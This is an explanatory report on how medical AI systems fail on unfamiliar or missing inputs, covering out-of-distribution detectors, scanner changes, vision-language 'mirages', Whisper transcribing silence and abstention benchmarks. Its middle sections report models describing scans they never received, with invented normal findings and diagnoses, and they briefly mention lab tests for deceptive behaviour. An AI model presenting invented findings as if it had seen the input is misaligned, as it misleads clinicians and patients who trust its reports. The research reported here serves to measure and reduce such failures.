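A less obvious mismatch can also cause many errors, as it did in the retinal system that Challen and colleagues mention. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which was built for Moorfields Eye Hospital in London to suggest how urgently a patient needs to see a specialist. Its suggestions were wrong for 5.5% of 997 patients scanned with the original make of scanner, and for 46.6% of 116 patients scanned with another manufacturer's.

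The system uses one network to label each point in the scan as one of 15 types of tissue or image fault, and a second network to suggest a referral from the resulting map. The layers of the retina looked different in scans from the new scanner. The first network could only assign one of its 15 labels to each point, and it marked unfamiliar structures as extra layers of retina. The second network received only the map, which was in the usual format, and it still produced referral suggestions.

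To fix this, the developers retrained the labelling network with 152 scans from the new scanner, and the error rate fell to 3.4%. They also ran the original system on 61 scans from a third make, and it got 16.4% wrong. The effect of a new scanner on the error rate therefore varies a lot, and a hospital can't predict it from someone else's results with a different scanner model.

Image classifiers can still perform worse when the scanner changes. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* (2026) tested classifiers that grade how abnormal cells look on tissue slides. It measured performance by the F1-score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive answers that are right. On slides from another scanner, the standard colour model's F1-score fell from 0.71 to 0.39 for moderately abnormal cells and from 0.44 to 0.14 for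 severely abnormal ones. For heart tracings, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist* (Ramanathan and Trayanova, 2026) warns that deep-learning models' behaviour may be hard to predict when the recording hardware, the noise or the patient population changes.

### Five ways to detect an unfamiliar input

A detector usually reduces an input to one number, and the system withholds its answer when that number crosses a threshold. The simplest detector uses the classifier's highest probability, and the system rejects the image if that probability is too low. This method needs only the classifier's existing output, but it misses every unfamiliar image that gets a confident answer, such as the robotic instruments. It also rejects familiar images that are ambiguous. Li and colleagues attribute both errors to the detector measuring doubt about which known class fits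 instead of whether the image belongs to the training distribution.

The energy score uses the raw scores instead of the probabilities:

$$E = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/T}$$

The detector treats inputs with high energy as unfamiliar. With $T = 1$, an image with class scores of 2 and 0 has an energy of −2.1, while one with scores of −8 and −10 has an energy of 7.9. The energy score can therefore separate the two images, even though softmax gives both 88%. But scores of 10 and 0 give an energy of −10, which the detector treats as even more familiar, so it misses unfamiliar inputs that happen to produce a large score.

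Distance detectors use the features from the second-to-last layer. A common version is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(z) = \min_c \,(z - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

$z$ stands for the features of the new image and $\mu_c$ for the average features of the training images in class $c$. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features normally vary, so a deviation counts for more in features that barely vary across familiar images. The result is the new image's distance from the nearest class.

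This detector fails when the network has never learned features that distinguish the new image from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training had never required it to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the detector identified the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. With larger networks, the researchers used labelled features to train a classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate the harder sets, which suggests that a better distance formula would not have been enough. Gutbrod and colleagues describe a similar problem with smoke in surgical videos. Their classifier had learned to focus on instruments, so smoke elsewhere in the image probably had little effect on its features.

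Another approach is to compare several models. Developers can train a group of networks from different random starting points, which is called an ensemble. They can also run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, which is called dropout. For a single diagnosis, Ibrahim and colleagues measure disagreement as

$$u = h(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

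where $p_m$ is the probability from run $m$, $M$ is the number of runs and $\bar{p}$ is the average probability. If two models both give 50%, $u$ is zero, because they agree that the case is a toss-up. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is again 50%, but $u$ is about 0.5. The measure therefore rises with epistemic uncertainty and largely ignores aleatoric uncertainty. It misses inputs on which all the models make the same mistake, which can easily happen because they usually share their training data.

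Comparing the outputs of several networks might have caught the change of retinal scanner. De Fauw and colleagues had five versions of the labelling network, which produced five very different maps of a scan from the new machine. They suggested using such differences for automatic quality control, but did not test how many bad referrals this would stop.

A quality check accepts or rejects the raw image or tracing before the classifier runs. It can use fixed rules or a separate model trained on acceptable recordings. One such model, an autoencoder, compresses a recording and then reconstructs it. It does this well for recordings like those in its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the recording is unlike them. Quality checks are good at catching loose electrodes and heavy noise, but they can miss a clear recording of a disease that the classifier was never trained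 on.

### Wrong body parts, new scanners and new diseases

Obvious mismatches are often easy to detect. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* (2026) describes a system tested on 400 chest X-rays mixed with 400 X-rays of bones from other parts of the body. The system rejected an image if any one of its detectors flagged it, and it caught all 400 bone images with few false alarms. *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* (Karimi, Farnia and Bae, 2025) describes a detector meant to keep side views of the chest out of a system built for front views. The detector was right 97.5% of the time and rejected no front views by mistake.

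Uncertainty estimates still miss some inputs that are obviously the wrong kind of image. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* (2026) tested a model for CT scans of organs. Its uncertainty estimate separated skin photographs from the CT scans with an AUROC of 0.98, but the AUROC for microscope images of tissue was only 0.73. The researchers had shrunk all the images to 28 by 28 grey pixels, which probably made the tissue look more like an organ scan.

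Gutbrod and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, running 24 detectors on 14 sets of medical images. One of their classifiers separates brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people, and another identifies dividing cells in images of tumour tissue. The table gives the share of familiar images that each detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Random guessing would flag 95% of the familiar images.

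| Detector | Brain: new scanner | Brain: stroke damage | Brain: heart scan instead | Cells: new scanners | Cells: other tumours | Cells: other samples and stains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 87% | 86% | 64% | 94% | 92% | 63% |
| Energy score | 88% | 88% | 76% | 94% | 92% | 63% |
| Dropout | 87% | 86% | 69% | 94% | 93% | 64% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 22% | 15% | 0% | 88% | 84% | 37% |

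The dropout detector in the table uses the confidence of the averaged result, not the disagreement between runs. Like the softmax and energy detectors, it was close to useless for detecting new scanners and new diseases. On brain scans made with an MRI setting absent from the training data, the softmax detector had an AUROC of 0.19, so the classifier was usually more confident about these scans than about familiar ones.

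Distance worked well for the brain scans and poorly for the cells, so success with one kind of image doesn't guarantee success with another. Results on everyday photographs also don't help much in choosing a detector for medical images. Detectors based on scores or probabilities tended to do better on photographs, while detectors based on features tended to do better on medical images.

The detector with the best overall results combined distances from all layers of the network, and the researchers had tuned it on examples of unfamiliar images. Its average AUROC was 0.99 for cells from new scanners but 0.72 for a different tumour type imaged on the original scanner in the same laboratory. In the second case, catching 95% of the unfamiliar images meant wrongly flagging 84% of the familiar ones. The detector seems to have detected differences in colour and texture between scanners much better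 than differences between tumours. A test that changes the scanner and the disease together can therefore make a detector look good at recognising new diseases when it is mostly recognising new scanners.

Image files normally record the scanner's make and model, so a hospital can detect a new scanner without using statistics. Its software could reject images from any scanner on which nobody has tested the classifier. Rare diseases are harder to screen out this way because the file doesn't include the diagnosis before someone has made it.

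Detectors for ECGs also catch obvious mismatches better than subtle ones. Ibrahim and colleagues used a public collection of 21,799 ten-second ECGs. They removed one group of diseases at a time from the training data and tested whether seven detectors could pick out the missing group. The detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.81. In a separate test, five of the detectors looked for recordings too noisy to use, and all five reached about 0.97 or more. The autoencoder scored 0.99 for noise but 0.59 for heart attacks, and the best detector for heart attacks, dropout with the disagreement measure, reached only 0.71. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers report the version of each detector that did best on the test data. They also kept the models small enough for a wearable device, and larger ones might do better.

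Even an imperfect detector can help. Ibrahim and colleagues screened the inputs to a small classifier with a detector that measures how far each recording is from typical ones. This raised the share of correct decisions by 15 to 19 percentage points. They counted a decision as correct if the system rejected an unsuitable recording or correctly diagnosed a suitable one. With heart attacks as the missing disease, the share peaked at only 63%, even with a threshold chosen in hindsight.

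A detector can also rank images well and still raise many false alarms. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested a detector that estimates how probable an image is under the training data. It was perfect on images very different from the training data. On more similar ones, its average AUROC was still 0.90, but catching 95% of them meant flagging 29% of familiar images. If ten in every 1,000 images are unfamiliar in this way, the detector catches nine or ten of them and also flags about 287 familiar ones. Staff who must check about 30 familiar images for each unfamiliar one may well start to ignore the warnings.

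Changing how a classifier is built and trained can make its probabilities more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (2026) modified a network that reads lung-cancer slides and used its class probabilities to flag slides outside the model's scope. The modified network caught 92% of these slides, and nine in ten of its alarms were correct. The unmodified network couldn't reach that precision. But the researchers assembled the out-of-scope slides themselves, and in a hospital where such slides are rarer, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

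### Detecting errors directly

A classifier may work well on images from a new scanner but fail on a scan that looks ordinary. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether detectors could find actual failures. The study examined a model already in use that outlines the liver on CT scans, and covered 400 patients from a cancer centre's internal database and 100 from outside institutions. Three readers judged the outlines and found that 18 of the 500 needed major correction. Many of these 18 patients had an enlarged left lobe of the liver, large cysts or extensive tumours.

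The highest softmax probability detected nine of the 18 failures and the energy score detected four. The best detector found all 18 and wrongly flagged about 14% of the good outlines. It measures how much of the surfaces of outlines from five versions of the model lies within two millimetres of each other. The model already runs all five versions to produce its outline, so the comparison adds little computation.

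Eighteen failures are too few to show that the detector would catch nearly every failure elsewhere, and its inventors ran the test. Still, the result is encouraging because the scans came from routine care and the researchers had set the threshold on 400 other patients. This required a radiologist to judge the outlines for all 400. Bennett and colleagues warn that updating the model may make the threshold less accurate, and someone would then have to collect new failures to reset it.

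## Findings reported from images and recordings that never arrived

A detector for unfamiliar images has nothing to examine if an upload fails, a link between two programs drops the attachment, or someone forgets to add the file. An image classifier normally stops with an error in these cases because it has no pixels to process. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, can still answer. It converts an image into tokens, the units in which it processes text, and places them alongside the words of the question. If the image is missing, the question alone is still a valid input.

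In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use the term "mirage" for a description of an image the model never received, worded as if the image were there. They distinguish it from the more familiar kind of hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to a real input, such as a nodule to a clear X-ray. A mirage can be correct, since "no abnormality" is true of many patients, but it is an unusually clear unsafe failure because the model had no image to interpret.

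### Phantom-0

For a test named Phantom-0, Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories that ranged from chest X-rays and retinal photographs to handwriting and number plates. They sent the questions to the models without any images. GPT-5 then judged each reply, which counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

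The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The scoring rule may inflate this a little, because it would also count a policy refusal that didn't mention the image. But the published examples are plainly mirages. GPT-5 answered a request to interpret a chest X-ray with a standard-format report of clear lungs and no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro described a large stroke on the left side of the brain. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with matching microscopic detail.

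The wording around the question strongly affected the mirage rate. Developers often tell a model to base its answers on the visual evidence, because this improves them when an image is present. With no image, the same instruction raised the mirage rate to 90–100% for most models. Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat products than through the programming interfaces that other software uses, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage. Hospital software could easily add such a line before detecting that the upload had failed.

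The researchers used a similar line to study what the models invent. They told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked it to describe the image and give a diagnosis. They did this 200 times each for a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common individual results, but the diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Because the prompt falsely said an image was attached, these figures apply better to cases where a file is lost in transit than to cases where a user forgets to attach one.

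Staff would probably discover a false report of a heart attack quickly, because they would repeat the electrocardiogram. They are more likely to miss an invented normal finding, such as the clear chest X-ray that GPT-5 described, because they would have no reason to check it.

### What the laboratories report

All of these models date from 2025. In a related test of two models from the same period, OpenAI removed the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often each model still tried to answer. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of about 34% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The rate for its successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, was 54% when the prompt left the answer format open and 89% when the prompt set strict rules, such as "Only output an integer".

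OpenAI explains that the newer model prioritized following the format over abstaining. A clinical program that accepts only "normal" or "abnormal" creates the same conflict. Its developers could avoid this by allowing a third value, such as "no image received".

Later OpenAI documents provide less information about missing images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a check for deceptive behaviour in a sample of ordinary conversations but gives no separate rate for missing images. The table of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists no missing-image test.

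Anthropic tests for "input hallucination", which covers any invented input. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for tools the model doesn't have. The other refers to missing attachments or contains unfilled placeholders. Mythos Preview invented nothing in 93.8% of its responses to the second set, compared with 91.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

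Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a further improvement, with Mythos 5.1 inventing inputs significantly less than earlier models. AI investigators ran about 4,100 sessions designed to provoke bad behaviour, and another model scored the transcripts. The results are average scores out of 10, so a hospital can't tell from them how often the model would report findings from a scan it never received.

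### Why training produces mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Each training example has an image $V$, a question $Q$ and a correct answer $A$. Training lowers a loss, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model with the best possible model that ignores the image, and prove that their losses differ by

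$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^{*} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known.

The more predictable the answers are without the image, the less a model can lower its training loss by using it. Suppose the right answer to "Is there a collapsed lung?" is "no" in 90% of the training examples. The uncertainty before anyone looks at the X-ray is then 0.47 bits, so even a perfect reading can't lower the loss by more than that. If half the answers were "yes", a perfect reading could lower it by a full bit.

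The second part of the explanation is that ordinary training data contains no missing or mismatched images. The loss therefore doesn't depend on how the model responds to them. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then averages over the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\,\hat{p}(v \mid q)\,dv$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for the missing image and $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ for how likely each image is, given the question, in the training data.

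This formula has the same form as the one for the missing lactate, but its weights come from collections of images rather than from similar patients. People tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, which would explain the lean towards melanomas and heart attacks. The model also describes one likely image as if it had received that image, whereas a sound estimate would give the range of possibilities. Unlike the result about the loss, the averaging is an assumption, although it fits what Asadi and colleagues observed.

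### Training a model to decline

If the cause is a gap in the training data, developers can fill it. Ahmed and colleagues first trained models to match each question with its correct image. They then showed the models every training question four times: with the right image, with a black image, with a wrong image of the same general kind, and with an image from another field. In the last three cases, the correct response was to decline to answer.

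They trained 15 versions of ten different models and tested them on 1,000 new questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays, pathology slides and scanned documents. Before training, the models produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the black or wrong images, compared with 3% to 18% afterwards. They stopped producing mirages for black images, and most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images that were still of the expected type. In smaller experiments, training on general examples of refusal did not have this effect, and the training had to include unsuitable images.

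The training also caused needless abstentions. Ahmed and colleagues trained one model four times with different random seeds, and the four versions abstained on between 3.5% and 25% of valid images. A hospital would therefore have to test the exact version it intends to use.

Software can handle a missing file more simply, by counting the attachments before it sends the question and stopping if there are none. Training is more useful for wrong images, which pass that check. Even a well-trained model can't tell that a normal-looking chest X-ray belongs to someone else, so the software also has to compare the patient's identity in the image file with the one in the record.

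### High scores without images

Mirages also affect what we can conclude from a model's test results. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos, with and without the visual material. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without it. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks and was near the top of that range for the medical ones.

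The researchers also published counts for three of the benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine) and MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects). They removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images. The last column of the table gives accuracy, with images, on the remaining questions.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Remaining questions, with images |
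|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 62% | 44% | 15% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 32% | 23% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 66% | 44% | 41% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76% | 48% | 67% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 45% | 73% |

In these counts, Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy, well below the 70% to 80% average, so the two sets of figures evidently came from different runs. Chance explains part of the accuracy the models kept. Random guessing among five options gets 20% right, which is a third of GPT-5.1's MicroVQA score. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, guessing would get about half right.

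Chance also makes the last column look worse than it should. The cleaning removed 77% of the MicroVQA questions, but it would have removed about 49% even if the three models had guessed independently and at random among five options. The remaining questions are those that every model got wrong on its first guess from the text, which helps explain why GPT-5.1 scored below chance on them. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned benchmarks only to compare the models involved in the cleaning.

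The researchers also tested whether the models were guessing. In what they call mirage mode, they gave GPT-5.1 the usual question without the image and did not mention that it was missing. In guess mode, they told the model that the image had been removed and instructed it to give its best guess and explain it. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23 subjects and lower for five.

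They hypothesize that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from what the question openly states, while in mirage mode it may also use patterns in how the test's writers phrase questions and answers, then describe an image to match. The request for an explanation may itself have lowered accuracy. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess in order to find and remove questions that don't need the image will miss some of those questions.

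A further experiment shows how much the wording of questions can reveal about their answers. ReXVQA contains about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. The researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of the questions and their answers. On questions held back from training, it outperformed all the leading models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

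The small model had learned patterns in how the questions were written and the radiologists had not, so the comparison hardly tested who could read X-rays better. The result shows that a high ReXVQA score is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays, but not that vision-language models ignore real images. Images raised accuracy by 18 to 40 percentage points in the table, and Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

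### Signs inside the model

A model might also ignore an image it does have, and neither its answer nor its explanation would reveal this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model had ignored its image in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output.

The researchers asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if it matched the answer given without the image and the wording was very similar. They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the model had said it couldn't answer when it wasn't shown the image. They then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict the label from the model's activations. To stop the probes from relying on the topic, they used paraphrases of the same question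 about the same image that had received different labels.

Simple linear probes on the models' main layers were right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 45% to 67% for a classifier that used only the words of the response. Probes that used the change in activations when the image was added were right 71% to 97% of the time.

The last result is less impressive than it looks, because the labels also came from comparing the model with and without the image. These labels can be wrong. If a model guesses "no fracture" without an image and then correctly reads a normal X-ray as "no fracture", its answer is labelled mirage-like. The activations seem to contain some information about the behaviour, but the evidence doesn't yet support using probes to warn of it in hospitals.

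Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that two different processes produce mirages. The model may answer from the wording alone, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. The probes worked best on short radiology questions whose text contains few clues, which would fit the second process. If they are right, removing clues from the questions would prevent only the first kind of mirage. The evidence is correlational, and they present the idea as a hypothesis.

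### Speech recognition during silence

Some clinical software also works from sound, such as AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Many of these systems first turn speech into text. The transcript should be empty when nobody is speaking, but Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 and that developers still use widely, often produces text even then.

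Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested several versions of Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech. The large-v3 version produced words for 62% of the clips of quiet room noise, 97% of the music clips and 90% of the clips of other sounds. All three OpenAI versions tested produced some output for every clip, if stray punctuation is counted.

Barański and colleagues had tested Whisper on sounds without speech in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), they found text in only 40.3% of large-v3's transcripts. Zolkepli used different sounds and ran the model without one of the built-in steps that retry a doubtful transcript, which probably explains some of the difference between the two rates. A hospital's rate would also depend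 on how its supplier runs the model.

Real recordings contain speech as well as silence, so the rates are much lower. Zolkepli summarises a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank through Whisper. The collection includes people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these invented passages, 38% were potentially harmful, for example because they described violence or made up associations between people or things. Whisper invented more passages for speakers with longer pauses. Aphasia causes such pauses, so the errors are more common for patients who may also find it hard to correct the record.

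The cause resembles the one Ahmed and colleagues propose for images. The part of Whisper that writes the transcript is a language model guided by the sound. When the sound offers little guidance, the model defaults to text that was common in its training data. It often produces subtitle-style phrases such as "thank you for watching", which probably come from online videos.

Training rarely corrects this behavior because the people who compile the data usually cut recordings down to the parts with speech, leaving very few examples in which the right output is nothing. The same practice makes the problem harder to detect in tests. Zolkepli searched two collections that both draw on online video for clips that made Whisper fail. Such clips made up 0.41% of the collection cut to speech and 54.7% of the uncut one.

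Adding silent and noisy clips to the training data helps, but a model can learn from them to write less in general. Zolkepli compared the original Whisper model with a Malay version whose developers had added only clips without speech to its training data. He then trained new versions on both such clips and recordings of people or synthetic voices saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent.

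| Version of Whisper | Writes words during silence | Transcribes the phrases when spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 61.9% | 69.8% |
| Malay version, trained with clips without speech | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's best version, trained with both | 2.4% | 82.7% |

The Malay version would score better than the original on a test that measured only invented text, but it misses more than half of the spoken phrases, which in a clinic could include a symptom or an allergy. Zolkepli's best version still wrote words for 48% of a harder set of real recordings without voices, so a separate detector that checks for speech first is still worthwhile.

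A speech detector would not catch a made-up finding when the recording contains a real consultation. Most notes with a heading for the chest examination include something like "lungs clear", so an AI scribe trained on finished notes could write this even if nobody had listened to the patient's chest. Radiologists often write "unchanged since the previous scan", and a model trained to produce reports from single images could learn to use the phrase for a patient who has never had a scan before. Software can check the image archive for an earlier scan, but it is harder to check whether a doctor listened to someone's lungs, because that may leave no trace in the recording.

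## Answering from an incomplete patient history

A woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since this morning and asks which painkiller to take. A doctor would want to know whether the pain came on suddenly, because a sudden headache can mean bleeding around the brain. The doctor would also ask whether she takes a blood thinner, because taking ibuprofen with one makes bleeding more likely. She has mentioned neither. Her message, unlike a form, has no blank fields to show what she left out, so the chatbot has to work out which facts are missing.

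Most consultations start with an incomplete history. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) notes that patients typically report their main symptom and often leave out when it started, past illnesses or the medicines they take. Test results may still be pending, or nobody may have ordered the tests. Doctors fill these gaps by taking a history, choosing each question based on the answers so far.

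Medical licensing exam questions measure how well a model answers after someone else has taken the patient's history. Each question describes the patient in a paragraph that contains every fact the answer depends on, because the examiners need one option to be clearly right. A model therefore loses nothing by always answering. By April 2026, the top model on Vals AI's *MedQA*, a public ranking based on such questions, had reached 96.5%, and the company had stopped running the test on new models because scores had hit the ceiling.

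Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that he and his colleagues would watch a model give a confident recommendation for a patient whose circumstances its training had not covered. The model's confidence score would be the same as for a textbook case. Lange said a thoughtful clinician would have asked for more information.

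### Deleting a decisive fact

One way to measure this behaviour is to delete information from exam questions. *Knowing When to Abstain* introduced the MedAbstain benchmark, which does this with 1,007 questions from the US licensing exam and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private question bank. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, chose the one whose removal would most obscure the known answer, and rewrote the question without it. The researchers then tested the models on four versions of each question, with or without that fact and with or without an option to abstain.

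The table shows results on the licensing-exam questions for six models that answered immediately, without seeing worked examples. The accuracy figures come from the versions with no option to abstain.

| Model | Accuracy, complete question | Accuracy, fact removed | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 43% | 38% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 41% | 22% | 28% |
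| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 48% | 13% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 56% | 3% | 4% |
| phi-4 | 69% | 54% | 1% | 3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53% | 45% | 1% | 1% |

Removing the fact lowered these models' accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, so the fact mattered to the answer, but removing it had little effect on how often they abstained. Qwen3-14B's abstention rate rose from 22% to 28%, and on the AMBOSS questions from 24% to 31%. Most of its abstentions on incomplete questions would presumably have happened with the complete questions too.

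Some of the altered questions were still answerable, so a perfect model would not abstain on all of them. The annotators thought an expert would decline to answer 38 of the questions, but the Qwen models under review abstained on only five of those. The models also abstained on two of the 11 questions that the annotators considered answerable.

The table covers small, open models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers also tested larger GPT models, but the published tables list their abstention rate as zero throughout, even for versions with no option to abstain, so those zeros are probably not measurements.

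Offering the option to abstain generally affected the models more than removing a fact from the question did. The researchers measured uncertainty by the size of a prediction set, a list of answers built to have at least a 90% chance of including the correct one, so a longer list means more uncertainty. Qwen3-14B's average list grew from 2.9 answers to 3.4 when a fact was missing, and to 4.4 when the question was complete but included the option to abstain. Part of the second increase occurs because that option is itself an answer that can be added to the list.

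For phi-4 and GPT-4.1, two of the more accurate models, the order was reversed. phi-4's list grew from 2.1 answers to 2.5 with the option and to 2.7 with the fact removed, as its probabilities shifted. Yet it chose to abstain on only 3% of the incomplete questions. Software that reads the probabilities might therefore detect missing information even when the model answers anyway.

With worked examples, Qwen3-14B distinguished more sharply between complete and incomplete questions, but it may simply have copied a pattern in the examples. After seeing four sample questions with answers, it abstained on 1% of complete questions and 10% of incomplete ones, compared with 22% and 28% without the samples. Only the samples shown with incomplete questions included any for which abstaining was correct.

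*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) changes the answer options rather than the patient history. Its benchmark, MedQAbstain, removes the correct option and adds "I abstain", which the instructions describe as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Leading models rarely chose to abstain, even when the researchers hid the question itself. Answering without the question resembles the mirages in the previous section, since the model diagnoses a patient it has been told nothing about.

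A missing correct option is a different problem from a partial history. The model has all the facts about the patient but fails by choosing the least bad diagnosis available. This can happen in a clinic whenever software makes a model choose from a fixed list of diagnoses that doesn't include the patient's condition.

### Asking, deciding or deferring

A model can finish an exam question by abstaining, but someone still needs to ask the woman with the headache about her medicines. MediQ, a 2024 benchmark, was an early test of whether models could ask such questions. It gives a model the beginning of a case and lets it request more information about the patient. According to Yang and Wu's summary of the result, directly prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse.

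MediQ measures how well a model asks questions by whether its final answer is correct. This is a weak measure because a model can score well by guessing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that one fairly small model gets roughly 60–70% of the MediQ cases right from the opening information alone.

Yang and Wu designed a test that also records whether a model chooses to give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information, or defer to a clinician. They took 50 cases from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patients, and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence in each, which made 200 situations. The prompt did not reveal how much evidence was hidden. A model that asked for more information then saw the list of remaining questions, picked one, received the answer from the patient's record, and had to diagnose or defer.

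| Model | Diagnosed | Asked | Deferred | Asked when nothing was left to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21% | 25.5% | 2% |

The first three columns give each model's first choice across all 200 situations, and the last covers the 50 with complete evidence. At least two models disagreed in 137 of the 200 situations, most often because Qwen asked while the other two diagnosed. The settings may explain some of the disagreement, since GPT ran with reasoning off and the others used their providers' defaults. Even so, a hospital that switched models and kept the same prompt could see very different behavior.

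Qwen's requests for more information when it already had the full record are not clearly a failure, because the model had no way to tell that the record was complete. DDXPlus records contain symptoms and medical history but no blood tests or scans, and a doctor might well want a test before naming a disease. Because the dataset does not label the right action, the results don't show whether Qwen was too cautious or Gemini too ready to answer.

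What the dataset does have is the correct diagnosis, and Yang and Wu use it to define their unsafe premature decision rate:

$$R_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{\#\{\text{diagnosed, wrong, and } e < 100\%\}}{\#\{e < 100\%\}}$$

Here $e$ is the share of the evidence revealed and # means "number of situations". The paper reports the rate for a simpler version of the test, in which Qwen could only diagnose or abstain. Qwen gave 93 diagnoses in the 150 situations with incomplete evidence, and 23 were wrong, so the rate is 23/150, or 15.3%. The paper doesn't report the rate for Gemini or GPT. For Qwen with all three choices, the paper's other counts imply 28 wrong diagnoses, or 18.7%, if each situation is classified by the evidence available at the start.

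This rate doesn't count the 70 early diagnoses that turned out to be right. If none of the 93 early diagnoses had enough evidence, unsafe failures would make up 62% of the incomplete situations. The true share must be lower, because a partial record is sometimes enough for a diagnosis, but the formula doesn't measure by how much.

Comparing the two versions of the test also shows whether letting Qwen ask questions made it safer. The table gives the final outcomes across the 200 situations.

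| Final outcome for Qwen | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| Abstained or deferred | 63 | 67 |
| Asked with nothing left to reveal | – | 25 |

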